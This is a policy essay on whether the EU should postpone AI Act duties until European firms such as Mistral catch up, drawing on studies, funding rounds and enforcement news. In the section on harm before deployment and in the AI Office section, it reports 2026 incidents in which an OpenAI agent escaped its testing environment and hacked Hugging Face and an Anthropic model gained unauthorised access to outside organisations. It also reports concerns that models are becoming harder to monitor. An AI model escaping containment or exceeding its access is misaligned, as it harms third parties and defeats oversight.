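Both sides quote Draghi's 2024 report, *The Future of European Competitiveness*, which attributes Europe's weakness in technology to several causes. One is a shortage of capital. The EU raises 5% of the world's venture capital, compared with 52% in the United States and 40% in China, and its AI start-ups receive 6% of global AI start-up funding, compared with 61% for American ones. Companies also struggle to grow across 27 national markets, and of 147 European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021, 40 moved their headquarters abroad. Industrial electricity costs two to three times as much as in the United States, a concern for anyone planning a data centre.

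Draghi also lists regulation among the causes of the gap. He counted about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and argued that only large companies can afford to comply with so many rules. He singled out the AI Act's computing threshold because some leading models already exceeded it. But he did not estimate how much of the gap each cause accounts for, so people who cite the report to show that the AI Act is holding Europe back are reading into it a weight for the Act that he never assigned.

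Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that American companies lead for reasons other than lax law. She thinks Europe could keep its rules and still innovate if it dealt with its fragmented market, its shallow capital markets, bankruptcy laws that punish failure, and its difficulty in attracting foreign talent. The dates support this. Amazon, Google and Facebook were founded between 1994 and 2004, while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in 2018. Europe had no equivalent companies by then, although it had only a 1995 data protection law and nothing like its present set of digital rules. The Brussels think tank CFG puts capital first, and wants a unified European capital market to address a "structural disadvantage in accessing frontier-scale funding".

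Bradford's argument shows that regulation was not the main cause, but it could still have done harm. The best evidence of harm concerns the GDPR. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. But an app costs little to make, so a modest legal cost can be enough to deter developers. It would take a far larger cost to deter a company from a project with a budget of hundreds of millions.

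*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a newer study of language models by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. It found that 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. For Britain, the figure was 7%. Using public sources, the researchers judged regulation to be the main cause of 56 of the 68 cases across the two markets, and factors such as a shortage of computing power to be the main cause of nine. Data protection law, especially its rules on training with personal data, was the usual obstacle. Meta delayed or held back about 26% of its releases in the EU.

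Researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed releases in Europe. This is limited reassurance, because the Act's duties for AI models applied only in the last ten months of the period studied, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. But delays were declining, and no public release came late to Europe in the first five months of 2026.

Public sources include companies' own statements, and many European policymakers suspect that the companies slow their rollouts "to make a political point", according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, sees the delays as a drawback that policymakers should weigh. He is right that they hurt people and businesses who wanted the models. But they fit oddly into the argument about European champions, because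 all four companies are American and a late American release gives a European rival a little more time without the competition. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about whether Europeans can build models, and postponing the AI Act would leave in force the law that the study identifies as the main cause of the delays.

### What happened to Aleph Alpha and Mistral

Aleph Alpha, whose founder Jonas Andrulis had called the draft rules potentially "existential", stopped competing at the frontier in 2024. That September, Andrulis told Bloomberg that having a European language model was no longer enough of a business to justify the investment. The company continued to build smaller models but shifted its focus to software that helps businesses and governments use AI, including models made by others. The cost of complying with the duties on general-purpose models cannot have caused this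 change, because those duties began to apply eleven months after Andrulis's announcement.

Fear of the AI Act could have held Aleph Alpha back even before the rules applied. Companies and investors plan years ahead, and a model designed in 2024 would have spent its commercial life under the Act. This is a fair reason not to read too much into the dates, and nobody outside the company can rule it out. But Andrulis gave a commercial reason when complaining about Brussels would have been easy and popular, and the Act's final text had already relieved the company's worst fears. Both facts count against this explanation.

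Mistral faced the same prospect and kept raising money. It raised €600 million in June 2024, after the Act's adoption, and €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the model duties began. In September 2026, a month after the AI Office gained the power to fine developers, it raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion, which Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* describes as the largest equity round by any European technology company. Samsung led the round, and the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund was among the co-leads, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (2026). Mistral might have raised more without the Act, but the Act did not make it impossible to fund.

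Mistral's Large 4 is still well behind the leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gives it a score of 26 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, which Maier says placed it tenth of 23 models in one comparison. The preview scored 38 in October, but on an older version of the index, so the lower score does not mean the model has got worse. Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that it is the best model from outside the United States and China. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, it scored 41%, level with the Chinese model GLM-5.3, while Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%.

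Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said the company had trained Large 4 on a 10-megawatt cluster, "a fraction of what all the competitors use" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Stock meant this as a boast about efficiency, but it also suggests that Mistral is held back by a shortage of computing power, which a later compliance date would not fix.

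### Britain as a comparison

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update!* (2026) reports that a year of government promises had produced little binding AI legislation by January 2026. If the Act were what kept European firms from the frontier, British firms should have reached it, or at least come closer.

Britain has no AI law, but that has not been enough to produce an independent company that competes with OpenAI or Anthropic. Its leading laboratory, DeepMind, has belonged to Google since 2014. A supporter of waiting could still reasonably point to the number of large-scale models Britain has produced, which is impressive for a country with less than a sixth of the EU's population. Epoch AI's count from 2025 lists 41 from Britain and 45 from the EU, with more than half of the world's total coming from the United States.

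Comparing Britain with the EU shows little about whether AI rules hold firms back. DeepMind started in 2010, long before anyone proposed the AI Act, so Britain's strength may have nothing to do with its lighter rules. Britain has also left the single market, which makes the effect of its AI rules harder to isolate. It still shares several relevant conditions with the EU, including a version of the GDPR and expensive electricity, and its companies must obey the AI Act whenever they sell there.

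### When would the waiting end?

No proponent of delay has defined "competitive", neither Draghi in his 2025 call for a pause nor the executives who wrote about European champions.

Whether Europe has reached the frontier depends on the measure. Europe probably first trained a model with more than 10^25 operations in 2024, before the model duties began. Mistral tied the best open models at coding in October 2026. But Europe has not matched the best closed American models, and nobody knows when it will. Arthur Mensch said in October that Mistral was only a few months from catching the American giants, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). If he is right, there is hardly time to pass a delay before Mistral catches up and the reason for the delay is gone.

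Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2 took as much computing to train as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released sixteen months earlier. Seven months after Mistral Large 2, xAI released Grok-3, which took an estimated 22 times as much. A company can improve quickly for years and still be behind, so if Europe delays regulation until its firms catch up, the rules may never take effect.

Economists have long discussed a similar bargain under the name of the infant-industry argument. A young industry may need some years of practice before it can compete with established foreign producers, so a government shelters it for a while, usually with a tariff. John Stuart Mill accepted this in 1848, provided the protection was temporary and there was good reason to expect the industry to manage without it afterwards. Charles Bastable later added that the eventual gains must exceed the cost of the protection.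 Economists now also ask why private investors would not cover the early losses themselves. The usual answer is that some of the benefit goes to other companies, for instance when trained engineers leave.

European AI might meet that last condition. It is harder to say that European AI meets Mill's condition without a definition of success, or Bastable's without an estimate of the harm done while regulation is delayed.

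Temporary protection has sometimes helped an industry develop. Réka Juhász (2018) found in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* that the French regions Napoleon's blockade sheltered most from British competition built up more mechanised cotton spinning and kept that advantage after the blockade ended. But the blockade kept British yarn out, whereas postponing the AI Act would leave American models on sale in Europe and free them from the same obligations as Mistral's.

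## What would Europe risk by regulating only after its own firms catch up?

Bastable thought an infant industry should be protected only if the eventual gains exceed the losses from protecting it. With a tariff, those losses come mostly from higher prices for goods. If the EU delayed its AI rules, the harm would fall on people whom AI systems misjudge or mislead, firms that build on models they cannot inspect, and bystanders who use no AI at all. Nobody has estimated the total harm, and the groups that want rules first each stress a different part of it.

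### People who already use foreign models

In March 2023, BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer associations, asked EU and national authorities to investigate ChatGPT, an American product. It did not want to wait for the AI Act, which was still years from applying. Bad medical advice from a chatbot does the same damage whether its developer is in San Francisco or Paris. If anything, Europe's lack of frontier firms strengthens the consumer case against delay, because it makes Europeans rely more on products designed elsewhere. Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen (2026) report in *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* that the region depends heavily on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

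The best reply is that existing laws would still apply while Europe waited. Data protection and consumer law already cover chatbots, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface sees that act as the main framework for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, including risks to minors and elections. But Böswald adds that the act does not regulate how companies train models or directly bind AI developers. The reply is therefore stronger for ChatGPT itself than for the hiring software that a firm in Milan builds on the same model.

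Polls suggest that Europeans want rules, though pollsters tend to ask easy questions. In a Eurobarometer survey for the Commission in spring 2024, 84% of about 26,000 people across the 27 member states agreed that AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American non-profit, asked adults in 25 countries, some of them in the EU, whether they trusted various powers to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. Neither question made people choose between earlier rules and stronger European companies, so the answers do not show how much competitiveness Europeans would give up.

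### Rights that start late

Digital-rights groups fear that if Europe postpones legal rights, it may never grant them. In late 2023 Agnès Callamard, secretary general of Amnesty International, told France, Germany and Italy to stop delaying negotiations on the AI Act, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. She wanted human rights protections in law before the EU's political term ended in 2024. The deadline mattered because the next Parliament might be less willing to pass these protections, and companies that had built products without them would have a reason to lobby against them.

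The AI Omnibus partly bears this out. Lawmakers kept the high-risk duties but delayed them, which leaves people without some protections in the meantime. For example, certain organisations will have to assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they start using it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that this duty now begins on 2 December 2027, and that the Commission is taking comments on a draft form for the assessment until 15 January 2027. The extra time may well produce a better form, but an organisation that starts using a system in autumn 2027 will not have to fill it in first.

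Early rules can also change what companies build. If developers know from the start that a recruiter must be able to overrule their software, they can design it that way, which usually costs less than adding the feature later. Late rules may not apply to the product at all, because the Omnibus exempts systems already on sale.

However, lawmakers who act early may regulate the wrong thing. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not properly address general-purpose models, and if the EU had passed it quickly, the law would have been out of date when ChatGPT appeared. This is a good reason to wait until a technology is better understood, or to write laws that are easy to amend, but not to wait for European companies to succeed, because the 2021 text would have been just as outdated if a French company had made ChatGPT.

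### Harm before anyone buys the model

In November 2023, AI researchers tried to stop France, Germany and Italy from removing binding rules on foundation models. On 28 November, a group of experts told the German government that a weakened or failed AI Act "would be regarded as a historic failure", according to Verfassungsblog. Two days earlier, Atomium, a European organisation for science, media and democracy, had sent the three countries' leaders a letter opposing self-regulation by companies, Euronews (2023) reported. Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined other scientists in opposing a law that covered only applications, according to Computable.

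Parliament's negotiators had mostly argued that the rules should be fair to downstream companies, but there is also a safety argument for regulating developers. A model acquires a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, while its developer is training it. A company that builds on the model can restrict its own product, but it cannot remove the ability, monitor how other customers use the model or stop thieves from copying it. Only the developer can do those things, so rules that bind only a model's users do not address these risks.

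Two incidents in the summer of 2026 involved no downstream company at all. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, the model library, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A law on applications would hardly have applied to either. The incidents also weaken the comparison that Mistral's Arthur Mensch made in 2023 between a model and an engine "devoid of usage". He could answer that an agent with tools is already a use of the model, but in these cases the developer was the user, so it would still be the party to regulate.

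Sceptics can reply that the incidents happened despite Europe's binding duties, although the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaching them. A more serious gap is that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and lawyers doubt that it covers accidents during that testing. The incidents are a reason to impose duties on developers, but they also suggest that the existing duties start too late in a model's development, and postponing them would not fix that.

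### What the AI Office has done with its powers

Before its new powers began on 2 August 2026, the Commission could see the most advanced models only if their developers agreed. OpenAI offered access to a new model in May. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic was under pressure over its Claude Mythos model but declined a meeting with members of Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Anthropic did offer ENISA access to Mythos before the powers began, though it was not obliged to.

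The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Most of the questions were about copyright. Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they keep people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

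The copyright requests followed a year in which the duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them. Euractiv found that many developers had published only a sketchy summary of their training data, or none. Some of these omissions may have been lawful, since models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Even so, they weaken the case for the sanction-free period that France, Germany and Italy proposed in 2023.

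The office has also opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on somebody else's model. The Milan firm can now report an American supplier that withholds information the firm needs. It could not have done so if Europe had waited for competitive AI firms of its own before regulating.

OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission on the summer's incidents before the public heard of them, according to Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both then handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin writes, citing Euronews. In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

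If a company does not answer a request, the Commission can repeat it and then fine the company for failing to reply. It can also evaluate a model itself or order the developer to take specific measures. The maximum fine for breaking the rules is 3% of annual turnover, which for Anthropic would be about $420 million, based on the $14 billion a year it reported in February. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said on 11 September that the EU could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as quoted in KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). He also wrongly called the Act "fully enforced", when the high-risk duties were still almost fifteen months away.

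So far the visible result is a growing number of requests for information. In November, The Future Society and other safety groups, joined by two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked for the means to check those declarations. Axel Voss, a German conservative and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. But four months is a short time for a new regulator, and the procedural rules for evaluating models and imposing fines only took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

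### Can Europe regulate what it does not make?

Europe has power over American developers because they must follow its rules to reach its customers. A company can respond by keeping a product out of Europe. GovAI's study of late releases found that some had done this, mainly because of data protection law.

European businesses that have built on a model would be hurt whether its developer left Europe or the Commission recalled the model. If a recall would shut down half the customer-service desks in Germany, the Commission will hesitate to order one, and the developer knows it. The Commission's threat of a recall becomes more credible when customers can switch to something nearly as good. This seems the best reason for Europe to want frontier firms of its own, and it supports funding Mistral and building data centres. The EU can do both while holding OpenAI to its duties, and suspending those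 duties in the meantime would give up the leverage that Europe already has.

Expertise is a second worry. Of the AI Office's 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. They supervise companies that can usually pay far more for the same skills. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at interface, warned that knowledge at the frontier builds on itself. She thinks Europe doesn't need to win the race to build the largest models but does need "enough technical depth in models and hardware" (quoted in Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means*).

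The EU has brought in some of that knowledge. Its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts includes Bengio and former OpenAI employee Miles Brundage, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control. It shows that a regulator can find frontier expertise without a frontier company nearby, although outside advisers with other jobs cannot replace permanent staff. Hiring more people would help sooner than waiting for a European frontier company to grow.

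### Von der Leyen changes her emphasis

In her annual speech to Parliament in September 2025, von der Leyen said that "European AI is crucial for our independence", as quoted in heise online's *Resilience 2.0*. The Commission's strategy paper that week promised to make work on the most advanced European models easier. Von der Leyen also promised heavy investment in "gigafactories", large computing centres where European start-ups could train such models.

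A year later, Soares and Jahangir report, she argued that Europeans could leave the development of frontier technology to others and still "be the ones who draw the greatest value from it". She saw Europe's opportunity in using AI in factories, hospitals, farming and self-driving vehicles. This was more a change of emphasis than a retreat from frontier development, since she still cited the gigafactories as an achievement and a Commission fund helped lead Mistral's funding round that same month.

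The new position weakens the case for waiting. If Europe can do well without frontier AI firms of its own, regulation no longer needs to wait for a European OpenAI. Europe also has more reason to care how foreign developers test and secure their models if its gains are to come from using those models in hospitals and factories.

Von der Leyen also called on Europe to "pace the frontier" and planned to invite the leading American laboratories to discuss the risks. She took the phrase from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had urged the industry four days earlier to improve its models more slowly. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators desks inside the company, and asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Much of what he described was already law in the EU, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei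 says the AI industry must slow down*, but placing evaluators inside the company would go further than the Act.

Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute was "not thrilled" to hear Amodei's rhetoric copied "almost wholesale". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails after the Commission had worked with industry to loosen its digital rules.

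### Why European companies would not slow down

Most of the European companies and officials whom Loeve and colleagues quoted that week were hostile to Amodei's idea. Mistral accused "some incumbents" of pushing for regulation that would favour them over competitors. Roland Lescure, France's finance minister, said the leading companies' self-interest was clear: "Making everyone behind them slow down so they can stay in first place". Germany's digital ministry said halting AI development was unrealistic, given Europe's need for digital sovereignty. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted to accelerate even though his company had been the victim of the OpenAI agent, but he endorsed the embedded evaluators.

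Lescure's suspicion is reasonable, but it depends on who would have to slow down. If only the leading firms did, Mistral could keep going and the gap would shrink. Ben Brooks of the German start-up Black Forest Labs objected more precisely that "arbitrary thresholds" separating large laboratories from new entrants would discourage open innovation near the frontier. A fixed threshold can have this effect, because followers reach it just as they are closing the gap.

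Daniel Abbou, who heads the German AI Association, called the debate about slowing the improvement of AI models "irrelevant" for European firms and said, "We first need to catch up on our technological backlog." No other statement from 2026 comes as close to claiming that Europe should wait until it has champions, but the AI Act does not impose such a slowdown. The association was more open to rules in November 2023, when it welcomed efforts to find a compromise between the self-regulation the three governments wanted and the duties Parliament wanted for every developer (German AI Association, 2023).

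At the end of September, Mensch went further than his company's first statement, telling CNBC that the American debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). He said companies need systems that can contain AI agents, because agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect". He was also describing a Mistral product, since he added that the company supplies its customers with monitoring systems for this purpose.

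Negligence means falling below a standard of care, and somebody has to set that standard. If Mensch is right that his competitors are negligent, the Commission has a reason to enforce the AI Act against them now. His own company, Mistral, has a mixed record on such rules. Its founders backed enforced safety testing in 2023, but in 2025 Mensch asked for a pause in the Act's duties on models. Mistral then signed the Code of Practice, which suggests it can accept those duties.
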